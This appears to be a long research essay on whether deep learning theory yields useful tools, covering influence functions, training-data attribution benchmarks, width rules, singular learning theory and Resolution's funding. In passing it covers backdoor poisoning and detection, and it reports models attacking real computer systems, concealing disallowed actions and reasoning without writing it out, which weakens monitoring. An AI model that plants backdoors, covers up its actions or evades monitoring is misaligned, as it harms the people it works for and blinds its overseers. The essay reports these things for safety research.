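The width rules have the longest history within deep learning theory. Lawrence Chan, the AI safety researcher who wrote *Quick paper review*, traces that history in a follow-up, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. In 1994 Radford Neal noticed that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and random weights is a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model of random functions. Theorists extended this to deep networks in 2017 and 2018, and then to training, which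 gave them the neural tangent kernel. Others worked out a limit in which, unlike in the kernel limit, features change during training, but at first only for two-layer networks. Meanwhile a team at Google Brain studied how signals travel forwards and backwards through a deep network before training starts. Greg Yang, who collaborated with members of that team, built a framework called Tensor Programs that covers both kinds of limit, and derived the maximal update parameterisation from it.

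So classical influence functions aren't a by-product of deep learning theory, although theorists later helped to explain what they estimate in a network.

### Searching for the words

Someone who wants to know where a language model learned a fact can search the training data for it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared search with influence estimates on an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million documents in its training data. The comparison used 5,415 facts, such as the country where a particular college is located.

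The keyword search, BM25, ranks documents by how many of the query's words they contain and gives rare words more weight. The embedding search uses a separate network to turn each text into a list of numbers, then looks for documents whose lists are close to the query's. Neither method uses the model under study. The influence method, TrackStar, corrects gradients for curvature, scales them all to the same length and takes their dot products.

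Chang and colleagues checked whether the top-ranked documents stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten documents and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The first score in the table is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first document that states the fact, so a perfect method would score 1.

| Method | Rank score | Facts with a supporting document in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
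|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Embedding search | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| Gradients, not scaled to equal length | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04 |
| Gradients, scaled to equal length | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding documents that state the fact, but TrackStar was 2.5 times as good at finding documents that change the prediction. Part of the reason for the difference is that models also answer from hints. Asked where a man named Alemayehu Shumye had died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, and TrackStar's top document was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Other results look like noise. For a question about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top document advertised a podcast about comics.

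The extra training step somewhat favours gradient methods because it moves the parameters along the document's gradient. The resulting change in the answer is roughly a dot product of two gradients, which is close to what TrackStar calculates. The step also measures the effect of seeing a document once more at the end of training, which may differ from the effect of never having seen it. Chang and colleagues couldn't test the effect of removing a document, because that would have meant pretraining the model again.

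The TrackStar experiments also give some idea of how much the theory contributed. In a smaller test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, unscaled gradients without any curvature correction raised the answer's probability by 0.35 points. Scaling the gradients to equal length increased this gain to 0.65, and adding the curvature corrections increased it to 0.90. The corrections have a basis in statistical theory. The benefit of scaling was mildly surprising, because scaling penalises documents with a large effect on the model overall, and one might expect some of those to have a large effect on the answer too.

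TRAK's rank score in the same test was only 0.001, compared with 0.401 when it only had to pick the right sentences out of about 300 candidates. Chang and colleagues attribute this largely to the lack of scaling and to TRAK's use of log-odds, which Park and colleagues chose as the output so that they could treat the network as a logistic regression. Getting the method to work at scale therefore meant dropping a choice that made sense in theory.

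### Other simple baselines

Keyword search fails when the cause of a behaviour doesn't share words with it, so attribution should have its biggest advantage there. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods on language models, tested this by changing names in the training sentences that supported each fact, for example from Microsoft to Google. Keyword search could no longer rely on matching words. On a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, it ranked 31% of the relevant sentences in its top 50, while LESS, which compares the directions of gradients, ranked 50% of them there.

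But the advantage of comparing gradients over another simple method, comparing the model's internal states, almost disappeared in a larger model. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama, comparing gradients found 62.6% of the relevant sentences, and comparing internal states found 62.5%. Comparing internal states takes about half as much computation, and the idea doesn't depend on a theory of training.

Attribution methods did worse on the benchmark's test of toxicity filtering. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and scored each method's ranking from 0 to 1, where a random ranking would get about 0.01. The classifier WildGuard scored 0.83. On a Llama model with a billion parameters, LESS scored 0.70 and EK-FAC 0.61.

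They then added examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests, which a developer would want to keep. WildGuard's score barely changed, but LESS fell to 0.48 and EK-FAC to 0.33, because both methods misclassified many of the refusals as unsafe. A classifier that takes the text as input can distinguish a refusal from an answer, but the two have similar gradients because they share a subject and style.

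Attribution wasn't worth the computation for choosing pretraining data either. A billion-parameter model trained on randomly chosen text averaged 49.8% on seven benchmarks. Choosing text by gradient similarity raised this to 50.3% but took 11 times the computation, and keyword search got the same result with almost no extra computation. A classifier for educational value reached 50.6% with 7% more computation. These gains are small, so the methods might rank differently in another setting, but the differences in computation would probably remain.

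### Removing data and training again

Retraining is the most direct empirical method, and attribution researchers already use it to check their results, but the number of runs is an obstacle. Jiao and colleagues point out that even the standard approximate test, which removes random groups of examples, requires hundreds of retraining runs.

An investigator with only one behaviour to explain may need far fewer training runs than one per example. If a single example in a million is responsible, the investigator can remove half of the data, retrain, and check whether the behaviour remains. The result shows which half contains the example, and repeating the process on that half finds it in about 20 runs instead of a million.

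Halving the data works badly when the cause is spread throughout it. If an attacker has scattered 250 poisoned documents at random, each half contains about 125, which may be enough to plant the backdoor, in which case removing either half would not prevent it. Dividing the data by source, such as website or contractor, would work better, since an attacker's documents may well come from one place. With 20 sources, testing each one takes 20 runs, plus some repeats to average out the randomness of training.

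If a fine-tuning run takes an hour, this takes a day or two of machine time and gives a measurement rather than an estimate. Blank and colleagues found the cause of OLMo's sycophancy in a similar way, by training on one part of the preference data at a time. So $k$ is low for fine-tuning data that comes in natural groups. It is very high for pretraining data, because few organisations can afford to repeat even one large run, and an estimate from the finished model may then be the only option.

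### Lawrence Chan's criticism

Chan's April 2026 *Quick paper review* applies the same doubt to the whole field, even to the width rules, which a simple toy model can reproduce. In the discussion below the review, Chan said that toy models of superposition have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory.

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Researchers studied it in very small networks, using much simpler mathematics than Tensor Programs requires. The work led to new variants of sparse autoencoders, which at least one leading lab uses in production. Chan says the useful part did not come from the later, more mathematical work on superposition.

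Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record: they worked in SteerRM, but a vector from a single pair of prompts steered Claude Sonnet better than they did. Even so, developers use them in production, and most theorists cannot point to a similar tool.

One commenter replied that the failure of theory is informative. If sophisticated theories of the learning process explain so little about frontier models, the complexity that matters is probably in the data, and people should look for a theory of data. The commenter compared this to studying neurons, which doesn't explain the brain but does show how much of its complexity lies inside single cells.

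Chan answered that a simple experiment had already made the point in 2016. Another of Chan's posts, *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, describes the experiment. At the time, theorists hoped to explain why networks do well on new data by showing that the functions they learn are simple in some measurable sense. Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on randomly assigned labels, and one classifier reached 95.2% accuracy on its training images. The same networks and training method could evidently produce pure memorisation, so no measure that ignored the data could explain why the networks generalise. On this view, theorists spent ten years confirming a lesson that experimenters had learned with little effort.

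Dmitry Vaintrob, who works on mean-field theory for neural networks, replied differently under that post. He imagined people before the Second World War worrying that the Sun would destroy the Earth. No single tool that physicists had could explain the Sun, but they were on the right track. Vaintrob argued that a theory accounts for only tiny fractions of what people observe until it has a critical mass of parts. If so, the by-products will be few and minor until late in the programme, and counting them today provides little evidence about the theory.

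Chan thinks the comparison makes deep learning theory look more advanced than it is. By the 1930s physicists knew what the Sun was made of and where its energy came from, and they could relate a star's mass to its brightness. Deep learning, by contrast, has only scaling laws and a few rough limits. Chan still wants much more research on theory, provided that any approach that aims to explain large parts of deep learning offers a clear new insight or surprising experimental results. Chan thinks singular learning theory has such insights, including that older theories ignored how many parameter settings compute the same function.

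Simon and colleagues could also answer that a toy model is a theory. Simplified networks that people can solve exactly are the first of their five lines of evidence, and they advise newcomers to value simple insight above technical complexity. By that standard, the toy models of superposition and the short derivation of the width rules are successes for theory, and Chan's objection applies only to the heavy mathematics. This is a fair point about what "theory" means, but it doesn't help a funder choose between people who prove theorems about infinite width and experimenters who are good at toy models.

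### Could have and would have

The value of $k$ depends on whether engineers would have found the width rules by experiment, and on how long that would have taken. Chan's claim that they could have found them may be true and still be a poor guide to $k$.

The rules treat a network's input, hidden and output layers differently, and each has two exponents to choose, one for the size of the starting weights and one for the learning rate. Without any theory, experimenters trying five values for each of the six exponents would face 15,625 combinations. They could instead vary one exponent at a time, which leaves 30 settings, or 600 small training runs if they test each setting at four widths and five learning rates. A large lab could easily run that many, though it might miss the right answer because the exponents interact. But somebody would first have to suspect that different layers need different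 treatment.

A toy model makes the search much shorter. The calculation for a hidden layer trained with Adam takes only a few lines, and engineers had used similar reasoning for years to choose starting weights. Light modelling of this kind, between blind search and formal theory, would probably have been enough to derive most of the rules.

That estimate benefits from hindsight, because a short derivation is easy to write once somebody knows the answer. Experimenters working without the theory had mixed results. They learned to lower the learning rate for larger models, but OpenAI's "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) still used settings that didn't suit every size. DeepMind's "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) gave better advice, based on experiments rather than infinite-width theory.

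Chan at first attributed the rules to Yang's genius, which would mean the rest of the field deserved little credit. Chan then read the earlier work on how signals travel through random networks, saw that it had built up results over years and made predictions that experiments confirmed, and decided that the first review had been too harsh. Without that earlier work, the rules would probably have arrived later or in a cruder form. Chan still doubts that the rules matter much for safety, and cites them mainly as evidence that theory can produce something useful.

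### Weapons, the pill and the video recorder

Two American studies in the 1960s tried to measure how much research done without an application in mind had contributed to practical technology, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions.

*Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) used teams of specialists to trace what was new in 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, such as the Polaris missile and a cargo aircraft, back to particular pieces of research. The teams documented 710 of these "events". About 91% were technology and 9% were science, and nearly all of the science was aimed at a military need.

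The National Science Foundation, which funds much basic research, responded with a study called TRACES. TRACES followed five civilian innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope, back as far as the 1850s. It classified about 70% of the events behind them as "non-mission" research, meaning work done for the sake of knowledge.

The usual explanation is that the Hindsight teams counted only work done after the Second World War, roughly the 20 years before the study. They found that basic research done to solve an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some of the undirected research took 20 years or more, so a 20-year window was bound to miss much of the undirected research. In TRACES, non-mission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

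TRACES' own figures allow a rough check on how much the window matters. About 70% of its non-mission events and 38% of its mission-oriented ones occurred at least 20 years before the innovation. Suppose there are 100 events, of which 70 are non-mission and the other 30 follow the mission-oriented pattern. A 20-year window keeps 21 of the 70 and about 19 of the 30, so the non-mission share falls from 70% to 53%. That is a large drop, but 53% is still far above Hindsight's 9%.

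Other choices must explain the rest. The Hindsight teams counted only advances that were missing from the previous generation of equipment, so they excluded any science that an older missile already used. TRACES covered new kinds of product and stopped at the point of innovation, before most of the engineering improvements. Its teams also classified events independently and used looser definitions. Each agency got a result that favored the research it funded. *H* (Lane, 2023), a chapter of an alphabetical guide to innovation policy, sides with Hindsight and calls the National Science Foundation's studies very unscientific attempts to discredit it.

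A study of deep learning tools would have the same problem. If it covered work from 2012 onward, when deep learning took off, it would credit influence functions to the machine learning researchers who adapted them, and if it went back to 1970, it would credit statisticians. In neither case would it credit deep learning theory. For the width rules, a study starting from 2012 would include nearly all of the relevant theory, but not Neal's result.

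Both studies also traced the routes that people took, which can't show what a different route would have cost. The Hindsight report acknowledges this kind of limit when it discusses the transistor. It argues that people who only wanted a smaller and tougher amplifier would hardly have invented the transistor without knowing the theory of electrons in solids. None of the 710 events could settle that claim, because it is a judgement about what would have happened without the theory.

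The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering had also hoped to calculate a return on research spending, as one might hope to estimate $k$. It gave up for the time being, partly because a single advance usually contributed to several weapons and partly because each weapon improved through a combination of a hundred or more advances. Influence estimates for language models also depend on a combination of Hampel's derivative, an approximation from research on optimisers, and enough computing power to calculate millions of gradients.

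Hindsight found that the scientific work that proved useful in the most systems, such as information theory and transistor research, was mostly independent of any particular weapon but was guided by people who knew the engineers' problems in detail. The theorists at Google Brain, who worked alongside people training large networks, fit that description well, so this finding may carry over to deep learning better than Hindsight's percentages do.

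### A verdict for each tool

In the table, "theory" means deep learning theory, including singular learning theory. It is necessary if nobody knows another way to build the tool, helpful if it probably sped up the tool's development or improved the tool, and dispensable if people had the tool without it or easily could have.

| Tool | Another route | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Classical influence functions | Statisticians already had the formula | Dispensable |
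| TRAK | The same formula follows from influence functions | Dispensable |
| Exact differentiation (MAGIC) | Calculus and a way to save memory | Dispensable |
| Backdoor filters, text classifiers and fast probes | Experimenters built them directly | Dispensable |
| Scaling laws | Experimenters found them first | Dispensable |
| Width rules | A toy model, or several hundred small runs | Helpful |
| Bayesian influence function and the backdoor detector based on it | A standard identity from statistics and physics, plus a sampler | Helpful |
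| Patterning | The same formula with other influence estimates | Helpful, on weak evidence |
| Local learning coefficient | Measurements of curvature give similar readings | Necessary for the exact quantity, helpful for the readings |

TRAK was derived through the tangent kernel, so it is harsh to call that theory dispensable. But anyone who had read Koh and Liang could have taken the classical route, and the most important repair at scale came from neither. For classical influence functions, theory was dispensable only for obtaining the formula. Bae and colleagues and Mlodozeniec and colleagues needed theory to work out what the formula measures in a network, which matters to anyone who relies on the scores.

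The backdoor detector is the best case for singular learning theory so far. Its formula is only a covariance, which a statistician could have written down decades ago, but the theory gave Lyons Keenan and colleagues a reason to look for backdoors in the flat directions of the loss. The detector then outperformed competing methods on language models. Experimenters might have tried the same thing by adding noise to the weights and watching which losses moved together, but there is no sign that anyone was about to.

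The verdict on the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is split because the estimates used in practice may not measure the quantity in the theorem. Nobody would have arrived at $\lambda$ by trial and error. But when Ji and colleagues kept their samples close to the trained model, their estimate was almost entirely Fisher information, which experimenters could have measured without Watanabe's work. In the discussion of Chan's follow-up, one commenter doubts that the theory's leading terms dominate when a network has far more parameters than training examples, and wouldn't be surprised if the usual estimates were far from the true coefficient. A defender replies that only experiments can show where such approximations hold. If the commenter is right, the theory's main contribution was to make people look for stages in training, which they then found by measuring something other than $\lambda$.

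The verdict on patterning is the most likely to change. In the bracket task, the theory led Wang and Murfet to training examples that few people would have picked by hand. The reward-model experiment lacks a comparison with other influence estimates, but running one would take little computation. Computing dot products of gradients would take about as much as one pass through the preference pairs, whereas the susceptibilities took 2,000 chip-hours. If the resulting weights reduced the preference for long answers just as well, patterning would belong with the dispensable tools in the table.

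## Cost, deadlines and the benefit to AI capabilities

Comparing patterning with other influence estimates would cost very little next to what funders now spend on alignment theory. In July 2026 Resolution announced a commitment of up to $160 million from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that Coefficient's chief executive called it the organisation's biggest grant yet for technical AI safety.

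### What the money buys

Researchers from UK AISI's Alignment Team and Timaeus founded Resolution in May 2026, according to its entry in Built In Charlotte's company directory.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation and is Resolution's only funder for now. Members of the same team ran the Alignment Project in Britain, which had £27 million available when UK AISI announced the project's first 60 grants. Resolution's base grant alone is several times that amount.

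Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and pays well above the norm for universities and nonprofits. It will also buy a lot of compute for language models that help with the reasoning and for small and medium-sized experiments. It rules out large training runs, so it can't check attribution on pretraining data by pretraining a large model again.

Only part of this would pay for a theory of deep learning. Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours that the first research areas would be learning theory, scalable oversight (supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors), complexity theory, personas, agent foundations and philosophy. If Resolution split the base grant equally among the six, learning theory would get $18 million. The real split may be quite different, but an amount in that range is a fairer cost to compare with the by-products than the headline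 figure.

### Theory as a filter for automated research

Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automating research. Coding agents have been good enough to run experiments since late 2025, and AI models have begun to settle well-known mathematical problems. Resolution cites the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

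With agents this productive, the hard part is telling real progress from results that only look like progress. Resolution argues that theory helps because it adds a different kind of check. Suppose agents produce 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good, and an experiment passes 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones. Then 9 good ideas and 99 bad ones pass, so only 8% of the remaining ideas are good. If they also go through a theoretical check with the same error rates, about 8 good ideas and 10 bad ones remain, and the share of good ideas rises to 45%. People can then supervise many more agents, because they spend less time on false leads.

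These numbers are invented and depend on the two checks having unrelated errors. If the theory and the experiment leave out the same feature of real training, a bad idea that passes one will usually pass the other. Resolution's claim that a proof is worth a thousand experiments is a slogan. Its founders accept that their proofs will concern toy models, so another experiment could always add confidence.

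Irving gives another reason to expect theory to automate well. A computer can check a proof, and AI models are best at tasks whose answers a computer can check. He adds that AI companies do hardly any theory, so Resolution is unlikely to duplicate their work.

### Less time, faster theorists

In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers choose to slow down substantially. Less than three months earlier, the forecaster among them who expected such AI soonest gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. In the update, they also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

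Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Because the forecast moved this far mainly on one rough estimate, it could move back.

Others forecast a longer wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many people are sceptical. Irving said in June that the wait would most likely be two to three years but could be ten.

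A deliberate slowdown is also possible. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. But a company can keep training models without releasing them, so this pause doesn't clearly meet the forecast's condition.

If the short forecast is right, Resolution will reach its planned size around the middle of 2028, after AI has already taken over much of AI research. That looks fatal for a full theory, but the same AI could also speed up the theorists. Suppose developers still have $W$ years of work to do before superintelligence, measured at the old pace, and AI speeds up theory $r$ times as much as it speeds up their work. By the time they finish, theorists will have done

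$$r \times W$$

years of work at the old pace, however fast everything goes. With $W = 6$ and $r = 1$, theorists get six years' worth of work done, whether that takes six calendar years or two at triple speed. With $r = \tfrac12$ they get three. So a forecast that shortens because AI is speeding up research needn't reduce what theorists achieve, provided AI helps them as much as it helps developers. A forecast that shortens because less work remains than people thought does reduce it.

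Six years' worth of work is still probably far too little for a theory that covers frontier models, but it could be plenty for a by-product that already exists in rough form. It should take months to test patterning on prompts that were not used to choose the weights, or to count the false alarms of a detector based on the local learning coefficient. Short forecasts therefore make by-products a larger share of what a theory programme can offer.

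In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen says the team aims to develop new theory for understanding minds. He says this work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he considers it generally more important to delay or stop the race.

Short timelines also make theory's by-products less valuable. A tool can't help until AI companies adopt it, and Resolution's founders say that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how deep learning works at frontier scale. If a company's AI agents can run several hundred small experiments overnight, they may also find something like the width rules without any theory. Getting such a tool another way would then take almost no effort, so theory would deserve less credit for it. The most valuable tools to have early are those that help people decide whether to trust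 AI agents with the research, because an untrustworthy agent can't be relied on to build them.

### What a cheaper proof leaves undone

Theorem-proving AI speeds up only part of a theorist's job. If proofs and routine experiments take half the time and AI makes them ten times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before.

Much of that other half is choosing what to prove. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and alignment doesn't have enough of them. For example, people often ask whether a misbehaving model is really malicious or just playing a role. Irving said he didn't know precisely enough what those words mean to tell the two apart. An AI can't prove a theorem about the difference until somebody defines it, and a bad definition would lead to correct theorems about the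 wrong thing.

A proved theorem can also be a poor guide to a real network. The free-energy formula from singular learning theory is an example. Murfet told Filan in 2024 that it describes what happens as the number of training examples $n$ grows without limit, and that the smaller terms it leaves out could prevent the predicted transitions even in toy systems. Take the earlier pair of solutions with equal losses and coefficients of 3 and 5. The formula favours the simpler one by

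$$(5-3)\ln n$$

which is 13.8 for 1,000 examples. If the omitted terms favour the other solution by 20, the posterior will prefer the more complicated one until $n$ passes about 22,000. The theorem is true the whole time, but someone who relied on it at 1,000 examples would make the wrong prediction.

Mathematicians, perhaps with help from AI, might be able to calculate the missing terms for a simple model. For a language model, they would also need a mathematical description of the text it learns from, which nobody has, and a reason to think that gradient descent ends up where the posterior would. Solving Levine's one-dimensional coin problem for networks of every width would be worthwhile, but it would provide neither. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but finding out whether a transformer trained on web pages satisfies those assumptions takes measurements.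 Ji and colleagues' trouble with the local learning coefficient suggests that such measurements can be hard to interpret.

AI agents can do many of the measurements too, but they need access to the relevant models. Resolution's founders expect companies to hold back some frontier models for long periods, and think outsiders may need much better security before companies will share them. Anthropic's pause on releases could widen the gap between the models developers use and those available to outsiders. Theorists outside the companies might then have to automate their work with weaker models, which would lower $r$.

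They aren't confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are honest. Language models make mistakes, and misjudging which direction is promising is much harder to catch than a mistake in a proof.

### Anthropic's team turns to the near term

Interpretability researchers have faced a similar choice between complete understanding and earlier benefits. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team changed course over the previous year. The team used to focus on fully explaining how networks work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some new basic research on how models think and generalise.

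The reasons come from current models, not forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, so investigators need to find out what caused each incident.

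Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly and measuring progress by experiment.

These teams study trained networks and weren't trying to predict what training will produce, so their decisions don't count directly against a theory of deep learning. They do bear on whether the theory is worth pursuing for its by-products. Demand for one by-product, training-data attribution, is probably growing, because Anthropic's team wants to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour and attribution is one way to look for them. But both teams had worked on an ambitious programme, had excellent access to frontier models, and decided that the quickest way to get useful tools was to work on them directly. Someone who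 thinks time is short has good reason to do the same, unless the theory can produce something that direct work would miss.

### Who else benefits

Nearly anything that helps people understand training can also help them train more capable models. The width rules are the clearest example, since they save developers compute whatever the model is for. Patterning reduced a reward model's preference for length, and it could just as easily select data for mathematical skill. Patel and Han's small training runs showed that better data also matters a great deal for capabilities.

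AI companies already have commercial reasons to invest in attribution. It could help them find the sources of false statements, discard useless text and get the same performance from smaller models. A grant for attribution research may therefore partly pay for something they would have built anyway. Companies have much less reason to let outsiders use attribution. Tracing an answer to its sources would reveal what a model was trained on, which companies keep secret to protect their methods and avoid copyright claims. Governments are unlikely to force them to disclose it. Attribution will probably reduce serious risks mainly by helping developers understand and repair their own models, much as interpretability does. If it also helps them build stronger models faster, it could increase those risks.

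When Filan raised this worry, Murfet said the answer depended on whether dangerous AI requires a deep new insight into learning. If it does, a theory of learning might supply that insight, and developers could use it to design better architectures. Murfet called the case for the research "more mixed" in that situation. If no such insight is needed, AI will become dangerous with or without the theory, and the theory adds little harm. Murfet admitted having no systematic way of weighing the two possibilities and said the group favoured directions that seemed to help alignment enough to justify the risk. Murfet also thought it would be extremely embarrassing for humanity to face disaster and then learn that a fairly small number of people could have prevented it by thinking hard for a few years.

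Progress since 2024 fits the second possibility better, because AI has advanced very quickly without help from singular learning theory. The theory is therefore less likely to remove the last obstacle to superintelligence, although it could still make superintelligence arrive sooner. A tool that made AI development 1% faster for two years would bring it forward by about a week. Losing that week would be worthwhile for a reliable way to find backdoors, but not for a slightly better learning rate.

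The best argument that safety gains more is that developers already have fast feedback on capabilities. They can change the data, run the benchmarks and keep whatever raises the score, so a theory only saves them some experiments. They get no such feedback on a harmful behaviour that nobody has thought to test for, or that will appear only in situations they can't create in advance. In those cases, they could learn things from a theory that they couldn't learn any other way. Two earlier results partly fit this argument. Jiao and colleagues found gradient similarity no better than keyword search for choosing pretraining text, but Reddy and colleagues' filter made models harder to attack by removing examples that an AI judge had missed.

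This argument holds for some by-products but not others. The backdoor detector does little to make models more capable. The width rules help a great deal with capabilities, and they help safety mainly by making small experiments more trustworthy. Attribution and patterning can help with either capabilities or safety, depending on which behaviour someone chooses to explain or change.

Researchers can consider this when deciding what to work on and what to publish. Resolution plans to publish openly and quickly by default, after reviewing whether the work could be misused. Before joining, Gillen worried that Resolution's work on automating research might improve AI capabilities and leave less time for alignment. Gillen's best guess is that Resolution will make good use of existing capabilities and avoid automation research that might improve general-purpose ones. Such improvements may be hard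 to avoid, because an agent that gets better at running alignment experiments has probably also become better at running other experiments.
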